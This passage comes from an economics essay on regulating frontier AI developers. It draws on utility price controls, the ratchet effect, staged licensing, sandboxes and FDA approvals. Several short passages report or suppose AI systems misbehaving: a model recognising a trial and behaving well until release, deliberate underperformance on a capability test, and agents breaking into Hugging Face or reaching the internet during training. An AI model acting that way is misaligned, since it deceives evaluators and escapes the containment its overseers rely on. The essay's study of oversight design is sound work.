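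In 1983 the economist Stephen Littlechild proposed a different rule for British Telecom, which the government was about to privatise. The company could raise its prices each year by no more than inflation minus a fixed percentage, X. If inflation is 5 per cent and X is 3, prices may rise by 2 per cent. Until the next review, the company keeps whatever it saves by cutting its costs. American regulators later adopted similar price caps for telephone companies. Abel (2000) reviewed the evidence and found that the caps were associated with lower prices and higher productivity. Companies generally responded more strongly to pure caps than to caps that made them share high earnings with customers.

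Under a price cap, the regulator still knows less about costs than the company does. It has to choose X and the starting price largely from forecasts that the company supplies, and the company gains by forecasting high costs.

### One row of Ofgem's matrix

Ofgem, which regulates gas and electricity networks in Great Britain, tried to remove this temptation with the Information Quality Incentive (IQI), a menu it introduced in 2004. As Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Framework Consultation* (2018) explains, a company's forecast determined its budget, its share of any saving or overspend, and an upfront reward or penalty.

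The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which hears appeals against Ofgem, published the matrix for regional electricity networks in *British Gas Trading Limited*, its 2015 decision on an appeal by British Gas. The figures below, in millions of pounds, are for a company that will spend exactly £100 million, which is also Ofgem's estimate of its efficient costs.

| Company's forecast | Budget | Company's share of savings or overspending | Gain or loss against budget | Upfront reward or penalty | Total |
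|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 97.5 | 65% | −1.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 60% | 0 | 1.7 | **1.7** |
| 110 | 102.5 | 55% | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 120 | 105 | 50% | 2.5 | −1.8 | 0.7 |
| 130 | 107.5 | 45% | 3.4 | −3.9 | −0.6 |

If the company forecasts £120 million, its budget is £105 million, because Ofgem's estimate gets a weight of three quarters and the company's forecast a weight of one quarter. The company spends £100 million and keeps half of the £5 million difference. It then pays a penalty of £1.8 million, which leaves it with £0.7 million, £1 million less than it would have earned by telling the truth. Without the upfront payments, it would have done best by forecasting £130 million.

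A company with higher costs also does best by forecasting them honestly. One that will spend £120 million loses £9.3 million if it forecasts that amount, £9.6 million if it forecasts £110 million and £10.3 million if it forecasts £100 million.

The weakness is that lying costs a company little. Exaggerating by 10 per cent costs the first company only about £0.2 million, and that figure assumes that its forecast has no effect on Ofgem's own estimate. If a forecast of £110 million persuades Ofgem to raise its estimate from £100 million to £102 million, the company receives about £2.7 million instead of £1.7 million under the formulas behind the matrix. Exaggerating becomes profitable once it raises Ofgem's estimate by about £0.4 million. Companies had good reason to hope their forecasts would have this effect, because Ofgem derived its benchmark by comparing the costs they submitted.

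### Why the forecasts stayed high

Companies' forecasts remained well above their spending. Ofgem found in 2018 that electricity distributors under the IQI had forecast 15 per cent more than they were on course to spend, and gas distributors over 20 per cent more. It calculated that the electricity companies had given up roughly £100 million in rewards by not forecasting accurately. Ofgem suspected the companies thought they could gain more by influencing its estimate. Other possible explanations it gave were caution and managers' preference for beating a target over maximising profit.

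These gaps don't prove that the companies lied. The scheme paid them to cut costs after they had made their forecasts, and wages and material prices rose more slowly than expected. Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Framework* (2018) reports that nearly all the network companies wanted to keep the IQI and argued that Ofgem had ignored such factors. Ofgem admitted that it couldn't know what the companies would have forecast without the scheme. But it had seen the same pattern over several price controls, and random forecasting errors should sometimes have gone the other way.

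A blunter incentive seems to have worked better. Ofgem promised to settle early and on generous terms with any company whose first plan was good enough. One group of electricity distributors qualified and received £173 million upfront. The others then cut £743 million from their spending plans, according to their joint submission to the CMA. Consultants estimated the qualifying group's total benefit at around £510 million, about twice what Ofgem had expected, but Ofgem thought customers probably still benefited overall. It also concluded that this approach needs enough separately owned companies to compete, which would be a problem with a handful of AI developers.

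Ofgem also changed the IQI after the companies had submitted their plans. Under the original matrix, a company that forecast and spent exactly Ofgem's estimate would have earned no reward. Ofgem then lowered its estimates of efficient costs, which would have left every remaining company with an upfront penalty. To avoid this, it made the terms more generous, at a cost to customers of about £290 million. British Gas, which paid to use the networks, objected that a reward announced after the forecasts couldn't have improved them. Ofgem replied that companies would stop trusting the scheme if it changed its estimates after they had submitted their plans and none of them gained. The CMA accepted that some change was justified, but it partly upheld the appeal and cut what the companies could collect by about £105 million (Oxera's *Electricity distribution*).

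### Menus that made little difference

Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, let companies choose from a menu for 2015 to 2020 after it had published its final cost estimates, so their choices couldn't improve those estimates. Ofwat had calculated each company's position on the menu from that company's business plan, and its table of final choices shows that companies left 21 of 28 positions unchanged.

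The companies had little reason to do anything else. *Future use of menus as part of price setting methodology* (2015), a discussion paper by Anglian Water, one of the companies, gives the example of a company that ends up spending 5 per cent less than Ofwat's estimate. It earns 2.53 if it predicted this and 2.50 if it didn't. Two companies that did change position said they had done so to keep their figures simple. Of the 12 regulation managers who replied to Anglian Water's survey of the industry, 11 rated the menu choice 1 or 2 out of 5 for importance, while 10 rated the incentive to have Ofwat rank their whole business plan highly at 4 or 5.

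For 2020 to 2025 Ofwat dropped the menu and based each company's share of savings and overspending on how its plan compared with Ofwat's estimate. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) sets out the proposed rates. A company that agreed with Ofwat's estimate would keep 50 per cent of any saving and bear 50 per cent of any overspend. One that forecast 10 per cent more would keep 40 per cent and bear 60 per cent. Under these terms a company can do better by forecasting less than it expects to spend. If Ofwat's estimate is £100 million and the company will spend £110 million, it loses £6 million if it forecasts £110 million and £5 million if it forecasts £100 million.

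In the 1990s, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) offered local telephone companies a choice of price caps. Under the first version, described in a court opinion published by Justia, a company chose each year between an X of 3.3 and 4.3 per cent. The higher figure required it to lower its prices faster but let it keep more of its earnings, which would appeal most to a company that expected large savings. In 1995 the FCC added an option of 5.3 per cent with no sharing of earnings, and most of the large regional companies took it.

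Their choice suggested that the earlier caps had been too easy. In 1997 the FCC replaced the options with a single X of 6.5 per cent and abolished sharing, which it said substantially undercut companies' incentive to be efficient. It based the new figure on studies of the industry's productivity rather than on what companies had chosen, but a company that had volunteered for a tough cap still got a tougher one two years later. A federal appeals court rejected the FCC's reasoning, and the FCC had to ask for new evidence. The FCC had noted in 1995 that sharing protected customers if the regulator had set X badly wrong, and ending sharing removed that protection.

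### What Britain does now

Ofgem replaced the IQI with rules that rely less on companies' honesty. Its *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) tied parts of companies' budgets to published indices of wages and materials prices, gave customers a larger share of savings, and introduced automatic corrections for extreme profits. Companies' share of savings now depended on how well Ofgem could judge their costs. In an example from Ofgem's 2018 slides, a company asks for £1 billion, of which Ofgem can check £600 million independently. The company keeps half of any savings on that £600 million and none on the rest, so its average share is 30 per cent.

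The consultancy Oxera (2021) reported a range of 15 to 50 per cent for electricity distributors' shares under the new rules, compared with 53 to 58 per cent for most distributors before. A company with a small share gains less by padding its forecast, but also less by cutting costs. Ofgem's *RIIO-ED2 Final Determinations Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledged the risk that companies would save less.

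The next round of controls, for gas networks and electricity transmission, began in April 2026. According to Oxera (2025), Ofgem allowed 85 per cent of the spending companies requested, up from 74 per cent in its draft decisions and about the same as the 84 per cent it allowed five years earlier. Ofgem still rewards good business plans, but the largest reward or penalty was 0.118 percentage points of the return on equity, or about £1.2 million a year for a company with £1 billion of equity. After two decades of schemes to get honest forecasts, Ofgem still cuts about a seventh of what companies request, which gives a company that expects the cut a reason to ask for more than it needs.

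### How much private information costs

In 1994 Frank Wolak estimated two versions of the theory on data from Californian water companies in the 1980s. In one, the regulator knew how productive each company was, and in the other only the company knew. The second fitted the data better. Large companies appeared to have a cost advantage when he ignored private information, but this was no longer clear when he allowed for it. A regulator that ignored private information might therefore approve a merger that saves no money.

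Steve Cicala (2015) measured the cost more directly by comparing American power plants that states had released from cost-based regulation with similar plants that stayed under it. The released plants began paying about 12 per cent less for coal, but no less for gas. Gas has a public market price, so a regulator can easily tell if a plant is overpaying, whereas coal varies in quality and is often sold under private contracts. This is what we would expect if companies overspend mainly where regulators can't check. For AI, it suggests that developers' claims about easily compared costs, such as computing time, need less attention than claims about costs only they can see.

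José Miguel Abito (2020) applied Laffont and Tirole's theory to American electric utilities to measure how much an optimal menu would improve on ordinary regulation. An optimal menu can contain many contracts, but a regulator may not need most of them. William Rogerson (2003) showed that a choice between a fixed price and a full refund of costs captures at least three quarters of the possible gain if all cost levels in a range are equally likely and each further saving takes steadily more effort. The British record also suggests that a short menu may be enough, since companies largely ignored fine gradations and responded to large, simple rewards.

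### Why a firm hides a low cost

A company that cuts its costs shows the regulator that it can manage with less. Suppose a price control lasts five years, and a company can spend £25 million on a reform that saves £10 million a year. If it reforms at the start of the first year, it keeps £50 million in savings before the regulator lowers its prices. At the start of the fourth year, the same reform would save only £20 million before the review, less than it costs, so the company will postpone it until afterward. Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which firms hide good performance because the regulator would use it to tighten their terms later.

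The ratchet effect can also ruin a menu. In the earlier safeguards example, the regulator paid 32 for 10 units or 24 for 6, and a unit cost the developer either 2 or 4. Now suppose the regulator returns a year later and can set any terms it likes. It will use what it learned in the first year:

| Low-cost developer's first choice | First-year profit | Second-year offer | Second-year profit | Total |
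|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units (honest) | 12 | 20 for 10 units | 0 | 12 |
| 6 units (posing as high-cost) | 12 | 32 for 8 units | 16 | 28 |

The low-cost developer now gains 16 by lying. The regulator could offset this by paying 16 more for the 10 units in the first year, or 48 in all. But a high-cost developer could then install the 10 units for 40, keep the remaining 8, and refuse the second year's terms, so the regulator can't restore honesty just by paying more upfront. Laffont and Tirole, who analyzed this problem in 1988, called the high-cost developer's strategy "take the money and run."

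A regulator that can commit to future terms does better by promising the same menu in both years. The low-cost developer then earns 24 whichever option it picks, so a token bonus is again enough to make it choose honestly. Baron and Besanko showed in 1984 that repeating the one-year menu is the best policy if costs stay the same and the regulator can keep that commitment.

The regulator will find it difficult to keep its word, because in the second year it knows that it is paying the low-cost developer 12 more than necessary. Armstrong and Sappington call this the danger of expropriation. They distinguish it from renegotiation, a danger that arises even if the regulator never exploits an honest firm. After a developer has chosen 6 units, the regulator will want to move it to 8 units for 32, which benefits the public and leaves a high-cost developer no worse off. But a low-cost developer that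 expects this earns 12 + 16 = 28 by lying about its costs, so the regulator has to let honest developers earn more too.

Philippe Gagnepain, Marc Ivaldi and David Martimort (2013) estimated the cost of renegotiation from contracts between French cities and their public transport operators. Cities either refunded an operator's costs or paid it a fixed subsidy, and subsidies were higher when the previous contract had refunded costs than when it had set a fixed subsidy. The researchers concluded that committing more firmly to contract terms would bring significant gains, mostly for the operators. This may explain why governments rarely make such commitments, since voters would see the operators' profits more easily than the efficiency gains.

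### An AI developer's candid report

An AI developer faces the ratchet effect if a candid report on its model leads to stricter rules the following year. Suppose the stricter rules would cost it $60 million a year and it plans four years ahead, so reporting candidly would cost it $240 million. In the earlier audit example, a developer that hid a result expected to pay $200 million in penalties. A developer facing that expected penalty would rather hide the result than report it.

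A fixed review period can change this. If the regulator promises not to tighten the rules for the first of those four years, reporting honestly costs the developer $180 million, and it reports. The drawback for the public is that the model spends a year under looser rules than the regulator now knows it needs. A longer period encourages more honesty but keeps the looser rules in place for longer. Developers may also rush to release models before a review, much as utilities postpone savings until after one.

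A safe harbour could protect a developer from specified consequences if it promptly reports a problem and follows an agreed plan to fix it. For example, the law could let the developer keep its existing terms for the reported model and apply stricter rules only to the next one. The developer would then be tempted to call every new model an update of the old one, so the law would have to define a new model by something the regulator can check.

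Aviation has long limited how officials use reported data. Since the 1970s, American pilots have reported mistakes to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator. NASA removes their names, and the regulator may not use the reports to punish pilots, except in cases of accidents or crimes. This works well for learning about common errors. It would work less well for frontier AI developers, because there are so few that officials could often guess who had filed a report, and because officials can't forget what they have read when they write next year's rules. The regulator may also learn of a violation that it can't punish.

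Any such promise needs an exception for serious danger. If a developer reports that its model can help an amateur build a biological weapon, no government will wait for the next review to act, and no developer would believe a promise to wait. These remedies therefore work best for moderately bad news, such as a safeguard that fails more often than expected. For the worst news, the regulator still has to rely on audits, penalties and whistleblowers.

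Utilities also have some protection against a regulator that breaks its word, because they can appeal to a body such as the CMA. AI developers could have a similar right to challenge rules that tighten before the agreed date. But appeals take months, and a developer with good lawyers could use them to delay rules it had known were coming. An appeal body also doesn't protect firms from politicians. In July 2025 the British government announced that it would abolish Ofwat.

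### Where the comparison with utilities fails

The IQI depended on knowing what a company had actually spent, which Ofgem could read in the company's accounts when a price control ended. Ofgem then paid or charged the company according to the matrix. AI regulators have no comparable record of how much less useful a safeguard made a model or, if nothing went wrong, how dangerous the model was.

A regulator could do something similar with test scores by asking a developer to forecast how its next model will perform on a specified hacking test, and rewarding accuracy. The result would arrive within months, rather than the years it takes for a utility. But a developer that forecast a low score could ensure one by making little effort to bring out the model's abilities, so the regulator would have to run the test itself.

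Utility regulators also had more to compare than an AI regulator would. Ofgem had 14 regional electricity networks doing much the same job with slowly changing technology, and years of accounts for each. Even so, it couldn't estimate their costs well enough for the IQI to work as intended. An AI regulator that copied the scheme would rely even more on the developers' own figures, and exaggeration is most profitable when the regulator depends on those figures.

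Mistakes may also be harder to correct in AI regulation than in utility regulation. If Ofgem sets a budget too high, customers overpay, but Ofgem can return some of the money through its automatic corrections. An AI regulator that leaves a dangerous model on lenient terms may see no error to correct until the model has caused harm.

AI changes so quickly that long commitments are particularly risky. A five-year price control suits pipes that last for decades, but an AI regulator that fixed the required safeguards for five years would be setting terms for models that nobody has yet designed. It would do better to fix the procedure, by announcing when it will review the rules, which evidence it may use and how far it may tighten them at each review. Developers would still be somewhat unsure of next year's rules, but they would know in advance how far the regulator could tighten them in response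 to a candid report.

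## Licensing a model in stages

Sometimes neither the regulator nor the developer knows what a model will do once people start using it. A staged licence lets them find out before everyone has the model. The developer may release it to a limited group first, and may release it widely only after the regulator has reviewed the results. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) compares this with economists' usual remedy, taxing firms for the harm they cause. The paper finds that the staged licence works better when developers are more optimistic about their models than the public is.

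### Taxing harm when people disagree about it

Suppose a model is either mild, causing $30 of harm a year to outsiders per user, or severe, causing $430. Each user gains $100 from the model, and the developer charges $100. Society thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the model is mild, while the developer puts the chance at 90 per cent. Expected harm per user is therefore $310 in society's view and $70 in the developer's.

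If the government bills the developer for harm as it occurs, the developer expects to pay $70 for every $100 it earns, so it releases the model to everyone, even though society expects to lose $210 per user. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this approach gives the ideal result when both sides hold the same beliefs. It fails here because the developer sincerely expects a smaller bill than society does.

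The government could instead charge $310 per user in advance. The developer would then lose $210 on each user, so it wouldn't release the model widely. It might still run a trial at a loss, because if the model proved mild, the charge would fall to $30 and the developer would earn $70 per user. But an optimistic developer overestimates the chance of that, so it will run a larger trial than is best for society. The government could correct for this by adding a surcharge for optimistic developers, but developers would then pretend to be worried to avoid it. A single surcharge for all developers would be too high for some and too low for others.

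### How many people should try the model

In Guerreiro and colleagues' theory, a trial with μ users has a (μ/κ)<sup>α</sup> chance of giving a clear answer. Here κ is the number of users that guarantees an answer, and α, a number below 1, determines how much small trials reveal (the lower it is, the more they reveal). For a population of N, the best trial size is

μ = κ × (αΛN/κ)<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>,

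or κ if the formula gives more than κ. The benefit-cost ratio, Λ, is the expected gain per member of the population from being able to release a mild model later, divided by the expected loss per trial user. With a population of 1,000,000, κ = 100,000, α = ½ and equal weight on the trial year and the year after, the example gives:

| | Society | Developer paying $310 per user |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is mild | 30% | 90% |
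| Expected later gain per person | $21 | $63 |
| Expected loss per trial user | $210 | $210 |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Preferred trial | 25,000 users | 100,000 users |

For society, the formula gives 100,000 × (½ × 0.1 × 10)² = 25,000. For the developer, it gives 225,000, so the trial stops at 100,000. The smaller trial has a 50 per cent chance of producing an answer and is worth a net $5.25 million to society. The larger trial is certain to produce an answer, but it exposes so many people that it has no expected net benefit to society.

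The regulator can limit the trial to 25,000 users. Every developer that is more optimistic than society wants at least that many users and will fill its quota, so the regulator doesn't need to know what any developer believes. If the trial shows that the model is mild, the regulator approves full release. Otherwise, it orders the developer to withdraw the model. This achieves the best result that society could expect given its own beliefs. The limit also works when a developer can't pay for the damage it might cause, which is another case where taxes work poorly.

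This trial produces information that neither side had, unlike the screening menus discussed earlier, which reveal what a developer already knows. The main objection to the trial is that if the developer is optimistic because it knows more, the limit ignores that knowledge. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that taxing realised harm works well when developers know much more than regulators, disagree with them little and can be held liable. In the example, though, delaying a mild model costs society $70 per user and releasing a severe one costs $330, so a regulator that can't tell knowledge from overconfidence has good reason to insist on the trial.

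### What a trial can miss

A trial is useful only if the developer can take the model back. If it can't, Guerreiro and colleagues' rule allows release only when the expected benefits already exceed the expected harm. A staged licence therefore suits models that run on the developer's own servers, but not models that anyone can download, because no one can recall the copies. Even on a developer's servers, some effects are permanent, since an attack method that a trial user discovers will still work after the developer withdraws the model.

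The theory also assumes that everyone sees the results. In practice, the developer runs the servers and reads the logs, and it has a strong interest in the trial going well. The licence should therefore specify what data the regulator will receive, and the regulator should be able to inspect the logs itself.

Small trials can miss rare harms. If a model seriously harms one user in 100,000, a trial with 25,000 users has only a 22 per cent chance of producing at least one case. Drug trials have the same problem. *How safe are new drugs?* found that 4.2 per cent of the drugs Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 later left the market for safety reasons, and that this share didn't fall over the two decades. It also cited a figure of 2.9 per cent (16 of 548) from an American study. So licensing seems to keep out most drugs that are dangerous enough to withdraw, but not all of them.

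Drug trials enrol patients who resemble later patients, but a trial of a model that is good at hacking will probably enrol companies the developer trusts, which won't use it to steal from banks. Such a trial can reveal accidents but will reveal little about misuse, so the regulator also needs testers who deliberately try to do harm with the model. A model that can recognise a trial might also behave well until it is released more widely.

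### A limit that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, consider the harder case in which no step can be reversed. They assume the developer learns as it expands, knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks. They recommend an "adaptive sandbox", in which the developer pays no extra tax for expanding up to a limit and can't go beyond it at any price. The regulator raises the limit when its own evidence improves and lowers it when the evidence gets worse.

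The paper calls this rule robust, meaning that no other rule has a better worst case for society. The worst case is taken over anything the developer might privately learn and however much it might like risk. Even under a robust rule, that outcome may be bad.

To see why the sandbox is robust, suppose a developer will keep expanding if it thinks the chance that its model is safe is above 50 per cent, while the regulator would want at least 80 per cent. Only the developer knows its own estimate:

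| Developer's estimate that the model is safe | Developer wants to | A regulator who knew the estimate would | Under the sandbox, the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Stop | Stop | Stops early |
| 70% | Expand | Stop | Stops at the limit |
| 95% | Expand | Expand | Stops at the limit |

If a developer stops early, it must have learned something that would have made the regulator stop too, so society benefits from the developer's private knowledge. If it reaches the limit, society is no worse off than if the regulator had chosen the scale itself. The developer in the last row is worse off because it has a good model but must wait, since the regulator can't distinguish it from the one in the row above.

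Koh and Sanguanmoo call the middle row "weak optimism" and show that it is the worst case for rules without a hard limit. Suppose a developer starts with a 50 per cent estimate that its model is safe, and an unsafe model has a 30 per cent chance of causing an accident at each expansion. After one, two and three expansions without an accident, the estimate rises to 59, 67 and 74 per cent. Because its confidence keeps rising, the developer never stops expanding, even though its estimate is still below what the regulator would require. If the possible harm grows much faster with scale than the possible benefit, the worst case under a rule without a hard limit can be arbitrarily bad.

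Rewarding developers for expanding inside the limit makes things worse, because a developer whose estimate has fallen to 40 per cent may keep expanding to collect the reward. A regulator should therefore avoid promising faster approval to developers that run bigger trials. The sandbox avoids some of the commitment problems that affect price controls. A developer can't get looser terms by pausing, since the regulator will take the pause as bad news.

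The regulator can apply this rule with few assumptions about the developer, but it needs a lot of evidence of its own. If it learns nothing from the trial, it has no grounds for moving the limit, and good models will remain subject to it. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't think worst-case reasoning is usually a good guide to policy, but they defend it for technologies whose harms would be sudden and extreme. That describes some of the dangers of frontier AI, but not most uses of a chatbot.

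### Adding liability to a licence

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, study how a government should combine approval before sale, the power to order a withdrawal, and liability for harm. In their theory, the firm and the government see the same test results and hold the same beliefs. But the firm pays for the testing, decides when to give up, and may earn only part of the benefit of a good product. The best combination depends on how much of that benefit goes to other people:

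| Benefit to others from a good product | Best combination |
|---|---|
| None | Full liability is enough by itself |
| Small | Approve and withdraw at the ideal standards, and use liability to stop firms testing weak products for too long |
| Large | No liability, with easier approval and later withdrawal |

The last row follows from how liability affects a firm that earns little. Suppose a product is worth $100 million a year to society if it's good and costs society $100 million if it's bad. Ignoring the value of waiting for more evidence, society should keep it on the market if the chance that it's good is above 50 per cent. A firm that earns only $20 million from a good product but bears the full $100 million loss from a bad one will withdraw it unless that chance is above 83 per cent. The firm also has less reason to pay for research. Henry and colleagues apply this to Covid-19 vaccines,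 which protect even people who never buy them. Several governments removed liability for these vaccines.

Some AI companies would like similar treatment, and AI may well bring large benefits that its developers can't charge for. But leniency is meant to keep firms from giving up research too soon, and Anthropic's huge commitments to computing power show little sign of that. The theory also doesn't account for disagreement about risk, or for catastrophes that withdrawing a model can't undo. For now, AI looks closer to the middle row, which combines a licence with liability.

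A licensing law should say whether approval protects a developer from lawsuits, because courts may otherwise decide differently for each kind of product. Henry and colleagues describe how the US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal approval of a medical device protects its maker from claims under state law, but ruled in 2009 that approval of a drug does not. If lawmakers offer this protection, they should at least withhold it from any developer that hid trial results.

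### When firms choose to apply

A licensing office judges only the products that firms submit, and firms choose when to submit them. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), Carpenter and Ting model a firm that knows a little more about its product than the regulator does and can run public tests, apply for approval or give up.

Suppose half of firms rate their product at 40 out of 100 and half at 30, and the regulator's standard is 41. A successful test raises those ratings to about 45 and 36. The regulator sees the success but not the original rating. If every firm with a success applies, the average product submitted is rated about 42, so the regulator does better to approve them all than to reject them all. It then approves some products rated 36, which it would have rejected if it had known their ratings. Carpenter and Ting find that a regulator can deter the worst products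 but can't screen out those just below its standard.

The risk of approving a product by mistake depends partly on the cost of testing. In one theory, an approval after little testing is more likely to be a mistake if the product comes from a large firm, for which testing is cheap. After long testing, mistakes are more likely among small firms' products. The FDA's approvals of new drugs over about 25 years fitted this pattern.

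Frontier developers resemble the large firms because testing costs them little compared with what they earn from a release. They can also adjust a model between tests until it just passes, which a drug company can't do with a molecule. An AI regulator should therefore be most suspicious of applications that arrive quickly and narrowly meet its standard, and should ask how many earlier versions failed.

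### Drug approvals under time pressure

A regulator's timetable can affect its judgment. When the FDA began to collect fees from drug companies in the 1990s, it accepted deadlines for its reviews. It aimed to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

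Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that approvals clustered just before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving the FDA's strongest warning. The 5.5 estimate is imprecise because there were few withdrawals, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 27.8.

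The FDA disputed the findings. According to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*, the agency's own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before a deadline, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers rechecked their work and stood by it. The painkiller Vioxx, which left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, was approved just before a deadline.

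The study can't prove that haste caused the problems, since drugs with doubtful evidence may take longer to review. But it is a good reason not to give an AI licensing office a short deadline after which a model is approved automatically. If lawmakers want a deadline, it would be safer to keep the model in its current stage after the deadline passes, until the office decides.

### Drugs sold before the last trial is finished

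Since 1992 the FDA has also offered accelerated approval, which comes closer to a staged licence. A company can sell a drug for a serious illness on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, if it promises to run a further trial to confirm that patients benefit. In 2022 the health department's inspector general counted 278 accelerated approvals. The confirming trials were incomplete for 104 of them, and for 35 of those 104, they were past their planned completion date.

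A study by Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff in 2024 followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017:

| Outcome after more than five years | Uses |
|---|---|
| Converted to full approval | 29 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Still undecided | 7 |

Only 20 of the 46 uses had been shown in confirmatory trials to help patients live longer or better, so the FDA had fully approved some of the others without that evidence.

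A company has little reason to hurry a trial that could end sales of a product already on the market. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, received accelerated approval in 2011. A large trial published in 2019 found that it didn't work, but the drug stayed on sale until 2023. In late 2022 Congress let the FDA require that a confirming trial be under way before the agency grants accelerated approval.

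Guerreiro and colleagues' licence avoids this problem because the developer can't expand until the results are in. Regulators should keep an AI developer out of most of the market until it has finished the trial, because a developer that has already released its model to everyone has, like Makena's maker, a strong incentive to delay.

### What a decade of sandboxes has taught regulators

Britain's financial regulator announced the first well-known regulatory sandbox in 2015. The sandbox let selected firms test new financial products on a limited number of customers under lighter rules. By 2023 there were about 100 such schemes worldwide, and the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required every member state to set up or join one for AI by August 2026.

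*Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen 2025) reviews the evidence and finds that it mostly concerns the firms. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that the British scheme helped young companies raise money and innovate, and Koh and Sanguanmoo put the increase in capital at 15 per cent. Nobody has shown that customers gained. The companies may have raised more only because investors took admission to the scheme as a stamp of approval.

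Allen also doubts that regulators learn as much as they hope. Firms volunteer for sandboxes, so officials learn nothing about firms that stay out because they already comply or claim the law doesn't apply to them. Officials who choose a firm for a sandbox may start to want it to succeed. In Canada, regulators kept special terms for cryptocurrency trading platforms long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox, and often acted on unfamiliar risks only after customers had been harmed. In a 2019 report, almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox required.

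Part of this criticism doesn't apply to a staged licence for frontier models. A financial sandbox loosens existing rules for firms, whereas the licence would restrict developers that can now mostly release what they like. Making it compulsory for the most capable models would also avoid the bias that comes from relying on volunteers. The cost would remain, and so would the regulator's temptation to root for a developer, which may be especially strong if it gets to know five companies very well.

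### Staged releases of AI in 2026

Developers have begun to release models in stages without a licence. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, because the model was so good at hacking. The participants used it to secure their own software. Guerreiro and colleagues treat this as an example of the limited trial their theory predicts, and note that people found the idea implausible when they first presented it.

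Glasswing was a limited test of safety. Anthropic chose the participants, who were defenders rather than attackers, and decided when the restriction had served its purpose. In June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that month in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, but could not establish how much better it was at finding them. Glasswing probably did more good by giving defenders a head start than by informing outsiders about the risk.

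OpenAI has added internal review stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The company also now writes safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for a given use. These measures cover internal use, which most laws barely address, but OpenAI both writes the safety cases and judges them.

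The US government relies on voluntary agreements to examine new models. In August 2024 its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. That December it tested OpenAI's o1 before the full model came out. The agreements let officials learn about a model early but don't let them stop its release. In the EU, the Commission can restrict a model that is already on the market, but developers don't need its approval before release.

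| Arrangement | First stage | Who decides on wider release |
|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements | Government testers | The developer |
| Project Glasswing | Organisations chosen by Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's reviews | Research, then staff | OpenAI |
| US drug licensing | Patients in trials | The FDA |

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when a trial is inconclusive. In the earlier example, the best trial had a 50 per cent chance of giving no answer. If the developer must prove that its model is safe, an inconclusive trial keeps the model off the market. If the regulator must prove that the model is dangerous, the developer releases it after an inconclusive trial, and the expected loss to society is $210 million a year. American drug companies must prove that a drug is safe before they can sell it, but AI developers mostly don't have to do the same for their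 models.

Placing the burden of proof on developers for every model would be a mistake, because delay also does harm. Carpenter and Ting cite a claim that the late arrival of one heart drug in the US caused over 10,000 deaths a year, and an FDA scientist's estimate that Vioxx was responsible for 27,000 to 55,000 deaths. They point out that the first figure lacks a rigorous method. Still, a regulator that considers only the risk of approving harmful products will keep too much off the market.

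If society had thought the example model 90 per cent likely to be mild, expected harm would have been $70 per user, less than the benefit, and under Guerreiro and colleagues' rule the regulator should have allowed full release at once. This suggests that the developer should bear the burden of proof only when there is already some reason to expect serious harm, such as a test showing that the unrestricted model can carry out advanced cyberattacks. For other models, the regulator should have to make the case for a restriction.

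### Harm before release

A licence to release a model does not prevent harm before its release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, when a regulator had no released model to withdraw. Developers can also use an unreleased model to speed up their own research, and thieves can steal it.

A strict licence could even increase these risks. If approval takes six months longer, the developer has sole use of the model for another six months, and a developer that fails to get approval can still use the model internally. The first stage of a licence should therefore start before staff or automated agents begin to rely on the model. OpenAI's review at that point is a useful precedent. A regulator could require notice of such reviews and apply Koh and Sanguanmoo's moving limit to the number of copies running at once inside the company, or to the systems those copies can reach,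 instead of to the number of customers.

Even that would come too late for some incidents, because the agents that first got onto the internet in May were still in training. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days after another research model gained limited internet access, and it now trains its frontier models without a live connection. A regulator can't use a trial to find out whether training is safe, because the trial would carry the same risk. It would have to set conditions on how developers contain models from the first day of training, and send inspectors to check.

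## Keeping the regulator independent of the firms that inform it

Inspectors who check how a developer contains its models will learn much of what they know from its staff, and some may hope to work there. This creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated firms at the public's expense. Audits, menus and staged licences all depend on the agency acting on what it finds, so capture can make them all useless.

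### How firms gain control of their regulators

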